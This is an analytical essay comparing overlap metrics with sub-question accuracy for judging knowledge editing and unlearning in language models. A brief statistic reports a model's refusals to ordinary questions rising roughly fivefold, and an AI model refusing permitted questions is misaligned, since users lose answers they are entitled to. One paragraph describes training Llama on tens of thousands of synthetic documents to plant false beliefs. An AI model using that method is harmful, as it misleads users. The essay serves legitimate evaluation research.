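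FT-M recalls fewer single facts than COIN but combines more than twice as many, so recall of single facts doesn't reliably predict how well a model combines them. COIN may combine fewer partly because it recites passages. The test allows 128 new tokens, and reciting a 90-word passage would use nearly all of them before the model reached the second fact. But in the printed example COIN fails in a different way, as its answer drifts to Louis XIV and the Catholic Church. Plain LoRA correctly identifies Christian Science but then invents a founder.

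Zhou and colleagues report a much better multi-hop result for COIN, 75.89 percent. They count an answer as correct if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write neither. Plain fine-tuning scored 71.66 percent by this rule, but its output exactly matched the new answer in only 5.63 percent of cases. Requiring an exact match is too strict, but the gap is so wide that the probability score is a poor guide to what a user would see.

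### Training on many versions of a text

If a model can recall a fact only after the words that came before it in training, one could train on versions of the text that put other words before it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran a controlled experiment of this kind in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote six-sentence biographies giving each person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

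| Biographies for each person | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five rewordings, facts in the same order | 41 |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

Models trained on one biography per person memorised the texts almost perfectly but still failed on most questions. Neither a larger model nor more than a thousand passes over the data fixed this. The models did best on date of birth, where they answered 33 percent of questions correctly. The date always came straight after the name, so this result fits what context reliance predicts.

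Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a simple classifier to predict a fact, such as the person's employer, from the model's hidden state at different points in the biography. When the model had seen one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding facts and not to the person. With five rewordings that kept the facts in the same order, accuracy after the person's name was still only 5.5 percent. Putting the same sentences in five random orders raised it to 97.0 percent.

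They also found that training on question-answer pairs about some people can help a model answer questions about others. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, with only one biography per person. FABLE's pairs might have a similar effect on facts they don't cover, which is another reason to hold some facts back.

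Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, worked on a far larger scale. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. For each claim, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model turned it into 40,000 invented documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, totalling about 20 million tokens. After training on these documents, Llama usually gave the false claim when questioned and applied it in related tasks, unless the claim was absurd.

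Slocum and colleagues compared sets of 40,000 documents that differed in how varied the documents were. In the least varied set, every document was a rewording of the original description. The rewordings worked about as well as the varied documents for direct questions, but variety mattered when the model had to use the claim indirectly, such as when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

### Why did rewording fail in one study?

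Zhou and colleagues also trained on several reworded versions of each passage, but got the opposite result. Rewording lowered scores at every position and did not remove the decline. They suggest that the rewordings added noise, or that the model came to rely more on context because the meaning stayed the same.

The order of the facts could explain why the decline remained. Zhou and colleagues describe their versions as varied in syntax and style, but do not mention reordering the facts. If the order stayed the same, each fact still followed the same earlier facts, though in different words. This would resemble the fixed-order biographies, where the employer remained tied to what came before it.

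It doesn't explain why the scores fell, since even fixed-order rewording helped in the biography experiment. The amount of training might explain the drop. Zhou and colleagues normally stop after at most 25 steps, and if that limit also applied here, the model saw each version only a few times. The biography models made hundreds of passes over their texts. Slocum and colleagues found that false claims usually took hold only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, while an UnKEBench passage has a little over a hundred tokens.

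The scoring may have added to the loss. Many expected answers in AKEW are phrases taken from the passage, such as "working in the bustling city of London". A model that has learned from rewordings may say that Edelman worked in London, which is right but shares few words with the expected answer.

Zhou and colleagues also tried splitting the passage into sentences, which helped late facts slightly but hurt early ones. They suspect that the model could no longer tell what "he" or "it" referred to. Replacing the pronouns could fix this. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced them with the person's full name and added five rewordings that kept the facts in the same order. Together, these changes raised the classifier's accuracy in predicting the employer right after the first mention of the name from 5.5 to 98.1 percent.

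An easy way to test these explanations would be to edit a model with several versions of each passage, either in the original order or shuffled, using full names instead of pronouns and the same number of passes over every version. A judge that accepts other wordings would then mark the answers by position. If order causes the decline, the decline should shrink for the shuffled versions and persist for the others.

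## How well do overlap scores track what the model knows?

A model can recite a passage and still answer questions about its facts incorrectly. A model that can answer nearly every question about the passage may also get a low ROUGE-L score because it answers in its own words. To judge how far overlap scores reflect knowledge, it helps to compare them with the scores of a model that has never seen the passage and one that has the passage in its prompt.

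### Before any edit

In tests by Wang and colleagues on the UnKEBench passages, the unedited Llama3-8B gets an embedding score of 71.83 and a ROUGE-L of 22.69. Its hit rate on the sub-questions is only 5.00 percent, so it knows almost none of the facts. The edit question usually names a person or a thing, and a language model can write a plausible paragraph about almost any name. Such a paragraph gets a high embedding score because the encoder responds mainly to subject matter. Wang and colleagues label this score "Bert-Score" but computed it with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the same sentence encoder that Deng and colleagues used.

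In their main comparison, Deng and colleagues report how the unedited Llama-2 does on MMLU and on unrelated questions, but not on the passages. ROME's embedding score of 76.52 may therefore be only a few points above the unedited model's, even though it looks like three quarters of the way to success.

The baseline also varies between papers. Jiang and colleagues used the same model, benchmark and encoder as Wang and colleagues but got an embedding score of 63.18, almost nine points lower, with a ROUGE-L of 23.67. Nobody had edited the model, so the difference must come from the prompt, the permitted answer length or some other detail of the test.

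The two papers differ even more for weak editors. MEMIT's ROUGE-L on Llama3 is 30.49 in one and 49.64 in the other, and ROME's is 23.74 and 40.00. For UnKE, which recites almost perfectly, they agree to within a tenth of a point. Anyone who compares a new editor with a MEMIT score from another paper could therefore be off by 19 points. This is an old problem with ROUGE. Max Grusky's 2023 review of published ROUGE results, *Rogue Scores*, found that papers routinely leave out the settings needed to reproduce them.

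A model can also score below the baseline. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of Llama3 on each passage, its embedding score fell to 33.29 and its ROUGE-L to 13.35, suggesting that it knew less about the passage than before. But its hit rate rose slightly, from 5.00 to 7.60, so the edit had taught the model a few facts even though it damaged its writing. On the other two datasets, the hit rate stayed level or fell.

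### With the passage in the prompt

A model that can read the passage while it answers is at the other end of the scale. The table shows this condition next to all the editing methods that Deng and colleagues tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat. FT-L fine-tunes one layer, and FT-A fine-tunes all of them. RECT is related to ROME, and MEND trains a separate network to compute the weight changes.

| Condition | ROUGE-L, edit question | Embedding score, edit question | Sub-questions |
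|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in prompt | 39.37 | 86.82 | 94.60 |
| Passage in prompt, plus worked examples | 40.30 | 67.42 | 93.08 |
| UnKE | 98.73 | 99.61 | 42.49 |
| AdaLoRA | 92.17 | 87.26 | 27.67 |
| LoRA | 85.09 | 88.05 | 34.49 |
| RECT | 48.33 | 75.79 | 5.36 |
| ROME | 45.05 | 76.52 | 24.44 |
| MEND | 44.05 | 69.99 | 24.17 |
| MEMIT | 40.96 | 75.90 | 26.39 |
| FT-L | 7.26 | 11.63 | 15.69 |
| FT-A | 0.92 | 2.56 | 8.74 |

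The model with the passage in its prompt answers more than twice as many sub-questions as UnKE's models, but its ROUGE-L is less than half of UnKE's and even lower than that of ROME and MEMIT.

In one example from Deng and colleagues, the passage describes Charles Strachey as a lawyer, judge and Liberal member of Parliament for Nottingham from 1868 to 1874, who supported social reform and workers' rights. After an edit with MEMIT, the model gives his dates as 1796 to 1867, which puts his death before he entered Parliament, and credits him with a law passed in 1870. After an edit with ROME, the model gives him a key role in the Reform Act of 1832. Both answers describe a lawyer and politician who wanted reform, so they share words with the passage, but nearly all the details are wrong.

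Deng and colleagues call prompting "cheating". That is a good reason to leave the prompted model out of a comparison of editing methods, but it doesn't show that the metric works. ROUGE-L compares two texts, regardless of where the output came from. If it measured how well an answer conveys the passage, a model with the passage in its prompt should score near the top, whether or not we count prompting as editing.

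A better defence is that the prompted model got a question such as "What is George Rankin's occupation?", not a request to recite, and may have given a short, correct answer. This is probably the main reason for its low score, but it means the score depends heavily on whether an edit has taught the model to answer by reciting.

However, the ROUGE-L score comes from answers to the edit question and the 94.60 from answers to the sub-questions, so we don't know how many of the passage's facts the prompted model included in its answers to the edit question. It may have left out many of them. Counting the facts in those answers would show how many ROUGE-L points it lost by rewording and how many by omission.

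The prompted model does better on the embedding score, at 86.82, which is close to LoRA and AdaLoRA. But this score is erratic. Adding five similar passages with their questions and answers to the prompt lowers it to 67.42, while BLEU rises from 34.18 to 40.12 and the sub-question score hardly changes. The prompted model then has a lower embedding score than a model edited with MEMIT, even though it answers 93 percent of the sub-questions correctly and the MEMIT model answers only 26 percent. Deng and colleagues note the drop but don't explain it.

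Across the nine editors that change weights, the correlation between ROUGE-L and the sub-question score is 0.77 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 would be no such relation). Adding the two prompted conditions lowers it to 0.13. ROUGE-L is therefore a rough guide to knowledge among models edited to recite, but it is close to useless once the comparison includes a model that knows the facts without having learned to recite them.

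### Editors that change places

Even among the editors, overlap scores and sub-question scores can give opposite rankings. AdaLoRA scores seven points higher than LoRA in ROUGE-L but seven points lower on the sub-questions. AdaLoRA also has the higher BLEU score, at 75.94 against 74.77, while LoRA has a slightly higher embedding score. A researcher with only the overlap scores would pick AdaLoRA, even though it teaches the model fewer facts.

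ROME and MEMIT also swap ranks, by smaller margins. RECT is the most extreme case. It has the highest ROUGE-L of the editors that fail to recite, but its sub-question score of 5.36 is below that of FT-A, whose output shares almost no words with the passage. The 5.36 may be an error. RECT's models still did about as well as the others on unrelated questions, and there is no obvious reason for a working model to answer fewer sub-questions than a ruined one.

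The newer editors show the same thing. When Wang and colleagues tested them on Llama3 with the CounterFact passages, UnKE had a higher ROUGE-L than AnyEdit (97.02 to 94.97) but a lower hit rate (32.64 to 38.94). The same reversal appears on the UnKEBench passages, with a smaller gap in hit rate. On the MQuAKE passages, UnKE leads on both measures.

There is also evidence on the other side. UnKE normally changes layer 7 of the network, and Deng and colleagues tried every layer from 5 to 12:

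| Layer | ROUGE-L, edit question | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.59 | 40.37 |
| 6 | 97.45 | 42.11 |
| 7 | 98.73 | 42.49 |
| 8 | 98.73 | 40.86 |
| 9 | 94.05 | 41.33 |
| 10 | 85.42 | 39.72 |
| 11 | 74.85 | 27.33 |
| 12 | 63.57 | 22.78 |

Here the two columns have a correlation of 0.96. With the method held fixed, when an edit leaves the model reciting the passage badly, it also teaches the model few facts, so ROUGE-L would be a reasonable way to choose the layer. But the correlation comes almost entirely from layers 11 and 12, where the edit starts to fail. Across the other six layers, ROUGE-L varies by 13 points and the sub-question score by less than three. ROUGE-L can therefore be used to detect a failing edit, but it is a poor guide to which of two successful edits taught the model more.

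### What the human ratings can support

Deng and colleagues did check their scores against people. As described earlier, three annotators rated 36 outputs for each of five editors. These are the averages, out of 5, for two of the three qualities they judged (the third was coherence):

| Editor | Correctness | Similarity to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 4.78 | 4.72 |
| MEMIT | 3.25 | 3.70 |
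| ROME | 3.39 | 3.59 |
| FT-L | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| FT-A | 1.06 | 1.47 |

Deng and colleagues correlated these ratings with the automatic scores for both the original and the reworded questions. They write that almost all the correlations exceed 0.95, but in their tables 18 of 33 do, and 31 exceed 0.9. These correlations are still very high, and readers could easily take them as proof that BLEU and ROUGE measure correctness.

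As mentioned earlier, the significance levels suggest that each correlation rests on only five data points. Anyone can check this from the p-values in the paper. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if the two quantities were unrelated. For a correlation r over n points, one first calculates

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

and then looks up t in Student's distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With n = 5, the factor √(n − 2) is √3 and there are three degrees of freedom. The two examples below are the correlations that the paper gives for correctness with BLEU and with ROUGE-1.

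| | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.9855 | 0.9504 |
| t, if n = 5 | 10.06 | 5.29 |
| p from this t | 0.0021 | 0.0132 |
| p printed in the paper | 0.0021 | 0.0132 |

The match almost certainly means that each correlation uses five points, one average per editor. If Deng and colleagues had used all 180 rated outputs, a correlation of 0.95 would give a t of about 41 and a p-value that rounds to zero at any number of decimals a paper would print.

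With only five points, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.42 to nearly 1, by the usual approximation. The five editors also differ so widely that almost any measure will correlate strongly with the ratings.

Suppose we replace all the automatic scores with a 0 for the two collapsed editors (FT-A and FT-L), a 1 for ROME and MEMIT, and a 2 for UnKE. These labels correlate at 0.991 with the correctness ratings, higher than any of the 33 correlations in the paper.

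The human study therefore supports the modest claim that overlap scores can tell a ruined model from a half-successful edit, and a half-successful edit from a near-perfect recitation. The annotators didn't rate LoRA, AdaLoRA or the prompted model, the conditions in which ROUGE-L and the sub-questions disagree most, so the study can't show whether LoRA or AdaLoRA taught the model more.

The annotators' ratings also raise doubts about what they meant by "correctness". They gave ROME an average of 3.39 out of 5 for correctness, but the printed example from ROME gets almost every detail of Strachey's career wrong. That example may be worse than most, or the annotators may have given good marks to fluent text on the right subject. They rated MEMIT's outputs as slightly more similar to the passage than ROME's, although ROME's were closer by BLEU, the embedding score and all three ROUGE scores.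 With 36 outputs per editor, a rating difference this small could be due to chance.

Deng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9855 between BLEU and correctness, but calculating it from the averages printed in their paper gives 0.950. They may have used the BLEU scores of only the 36 sampled outputs, which would be sensible, but they don't say so.

A more useful check would correlate scores and ratings for individual answers from the same editor. This would show whether an answer with a ROUGE-L of 80 is more accurate than one with 60, and it would need no ratings beyond those Deng and colleagues had already collected.

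### Right answers with low scores, wrong answers with high ones

Researchers in other fields have tested overlap scores more thoroughly. In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues had people judge whether automatic summaries were faithful to their sources. Programs that test whether one text follows from another matched those judgements better than the overlap score ROUGE did. Researchers kept using ROUGE, including in work on detecting hallucinations, where a method has to guess which of a model's answers are false.

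*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-examined that research. Its experiments used about 11,600 questions from three collections, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Following common practice, an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 with the expected answer was at least 0.3. The paper prints three examples of how this goes wrong. The scores in this table follow from the definition of F1:

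| What the question asks for | Expected answer | Model's answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When *Pride and Prejudice* was written | "1813" | A 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends in "1813" | 0.15 | Wrong |
| One element a topographic map shows | "Relief" | "Elevation" | 0 | Wrong |
| Number of episodes in a season of *Grey's Anatomy* | "24 episodes" | "23 episodes" | 0.50 | Correct |

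The most frequent error was penalising long answers. If the output contains all r words of the expected answer, F1 is 2r/(c + r), where c is the output's length in words. To reach the 0.3 threshold, the output can be at most 5.67 times as long as the expected answer. When the expected answer is one word, the limit is five words, so a correct sentence of ordinary length fails. In the experiments, every answer longer than 100 tokens fell below the threshold, whether or not it was true.

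This can distort the comparison between two models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, according to ROUGE-L and to a model judge (GPT-4o-mini). One prompt only asked for brief answers, and the other also gave five examples.

| Model | Prompt | ROUGE-L | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Instruction only | 24.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama | With examples | 28.1 | 29.2 |
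| Mistral | Instruction only | 7.8 | 39.0 |
| Mistral | With examples | 20.9 | 35.8 |

With the instruction alone, Llama's accuracy was three times Mistral's when measured by ROUGE-L, but the two were four points apart when the judge scored the answers. Adding examples raised Llama's ROUGE-L accuracy but lowered its judge-scored accuracy by 14 points. Part of that drop came from refusals, which rose from 139 to 692 of the 3,610 questions. ROUGE-L accuracy rose anyway because the remaining answers were shorter and closer in form to the expected ones.

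Answer length could similarly distort overlap scores for edited models, since editors differ in how long their models' answers are. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a Mistral answer that ROUGE-L marked wrong was longer than one it marked right 91 percent of the time. When the judge did the marking, this was true only 64 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent.

The reported success of several detection methods shrank in the same way. In the largest drop, one method's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a decrease of 31 percent. The paper gives this drop as 45.9 percent because it divides the difference by the lower score instead of the starting score.

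Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers to see which measure was right. They agreed that 40 percent of the answers ROUGE-L had marked wrong were wrong, compared with 74 percent of those the judge had marked wrong. But the sample was deliberately weighted toward answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so it exaggerates how often ROUGE-L errs on ordinary answers and provides little evidence about mistakes that both make.

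The same paper also offers some support for ROUGE. One can test ROUGE without a fixed threshold by measuring how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, treating the judge's verdicts as the truth. Guessing would again get 50 percent.

| Score | Llama's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 87.8 | 82.5 |
| BERTScore | 76.9 | 73.0 |
| BLEU | 62.4 | 68.2 |

ROUGE-L ranks short answers fairly well, and better than BERTScore, even though researchers introduced BERTScore to improve on word matching. Much of the error comes from converting the score to a pass or fail at a threshold that isn't adjusted for length.

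Length also makes embedding scores less reliable, because the vector for a whole paragraph is not very close to the vector for a name, even when the paragraph contains the name. Wang and colleagues used the sentence encoder to compare each answer to a sub-question with the short expected answer. On the CounterFact passages, AnyEdit almost doubled Llama3's hit rate, from 20.22 to 38.94, but its embedding score only rose from 26.37 to 30.41. On the MQuAKE passages, fine-tuning a single layer lowered the hit rate from 25.88 to 18.16 but raised the embedding score slightly.

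These studies concern short answers, where the usual mistake is to reject something true. With a recited passage the danger is the opposite one, as the wrong novelist in the example about *The Firm* showed. Negation makes the point even more sharply than a swapped name. Suppose an edited model recites all 85 words about George Rankin but adds "not" in three places. He has not been involved in politics for over a decade, has not served on the city council and has not been an advocate for political causes. The scores for this recitation follow from the definitions:

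| Score | Value (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 100 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 98.3 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 94.7 |
| BLEU | 91.2 |

Adding "not" doesn't change recall, because every word of the passage is still there in the right order. BLEU falls most, because each "not" breaks up several word sequences, but a model that contradicted its passages this way throughout would still have a higher BLEU than every editor in Deng and colleagues' comparison except UnKE. Editors are unlikely to make errors like these. Wrong numbers and names are more plausible, and each changes only about one word in 85.

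### Comparing models that know with models that don't

All of these checks require a person or another model to decide whether an answer is correct. Research on unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model, offers a method that avoids this. Researchers can train some models on a set of invented facts and others without them, then test whether a score separates the two groups. They know in advance which group each model belongs to because they control the training.

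Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, did this with invented authors, so that no model could know the facts from elsewhere. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model with the target facts, in different formats such as biographies or questions and answers, and 30 versions on similar texts without those facts. They then calculated how often a model from the first group scored higher than one from the second. These are some of the 12 measures they compared:

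| Measure | How often the informed model scores higher (percent) |
|---|---|
| ROUGE | 79 |
| Probability of the answer | 82 |
| ROUGE with paraphrases | 89 |
| Exact Memorization | 90 |
| Extraction Strength | 92 |
| Truth Ratio | 95 |

ROUGE gets about one pair in five wrong. Dorna and colleagues explain that a model can match parts of the expected answer that have nothing to do with the fact being tested. For example, if the question is where an author was born, an answer that repeats the author's name and the form of the sentence will share many words with the expected one, even if it gets the birthplace wrong. Truth Ratio avoids this by comparing the probability of a correct answer with the probabilities of similar wrong answers.

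The result for paraphrases suggests that a good ROUGE score on reworded questions is better evidence of knowledge than a good score on the original wording. If so, UnKE's 77.70 on reworded questions deserves more attention in judging its edits than its 98.73 on the original questions. The inference isn't certain, because the experiment used answers about a sentence long and a model with one billion weights.

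*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the test with the same numbers of models and got 72 percent for ROUGE. It also notes that ROUGE can drop for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For instance, storing a model's weights with fewer digits can make its writing worse, which lowers the score even if the model still knows the fact. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that ROUGE-L sometimes indicates that a model has forgotten something it still knows, and sometimes misses real forgetting. That study replaced ROUGE-L with a yes-or-no judgement by Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same model that Liu and colleagues use to mark sub-questions.

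Overlap scores sometimes do well in such tests. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on models that process both images and text. Of 13 measures, BLEU had the best overall reliability, which combines how well a measure separates the two groups with how stable it is when someone compresses or retrains the model. KS-Test, a statistical test, separated the groups better but was less stable. BLEU was the weakest of the three scores in *The Illusion of Progress*, so the ranking of these scores depends on the task.

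### When the wording is the point

ROUGE and BLEU also have practical advantages. Scoring two answers for each of 1,000 passages takes minutes on an ordinary computer and costs almost nothing, so researchers can repeat it for every setting they try. If they state the scoring settings, anyone can recalculate the same score years later, whereas a commercial judge model may change or disappear. Judge models also make errors that can shrink the measured differences between models, as the tests on biographies showed. Overlap scores only compare wording, so they can't reject a counterfactual answer, such as one saying that Iveco makes phones, for being untrue.

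The table from Dorna and colleagues also supports measuring exact wording. Extraction Strength, which had the best overall result in their study, measures how little of a text the model needs to be given to complete the rest word for word. Exact Memorization, which came second, is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Both measure reproduction without regard to meaning, and both separated the informed models from the others much better than ROUGE did. A model's ability to continue a training text word for word is good evidence that it retained something from the training, but weaker evidence that it can use the facts.

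For some passages, such as the poems in EditEverything, the model should learn the exact wording, and a judge that accepts other wordings would let a summary pass. The same is true of laws, software licences, and code that the model must reproduce exactly. If a program only has to work, running it is a better test than comparing its text with the original.

Even in these cases, an average overlap score can give too little weight to serious errors. Replacing "shall" with "may" in a 100-word contract clause turns a duty into an option, but the clause still gets a ROUGE-1 score of 99. When every word matters, the share of passages that the model reproduces without error is more informative and just as easy to calculate.
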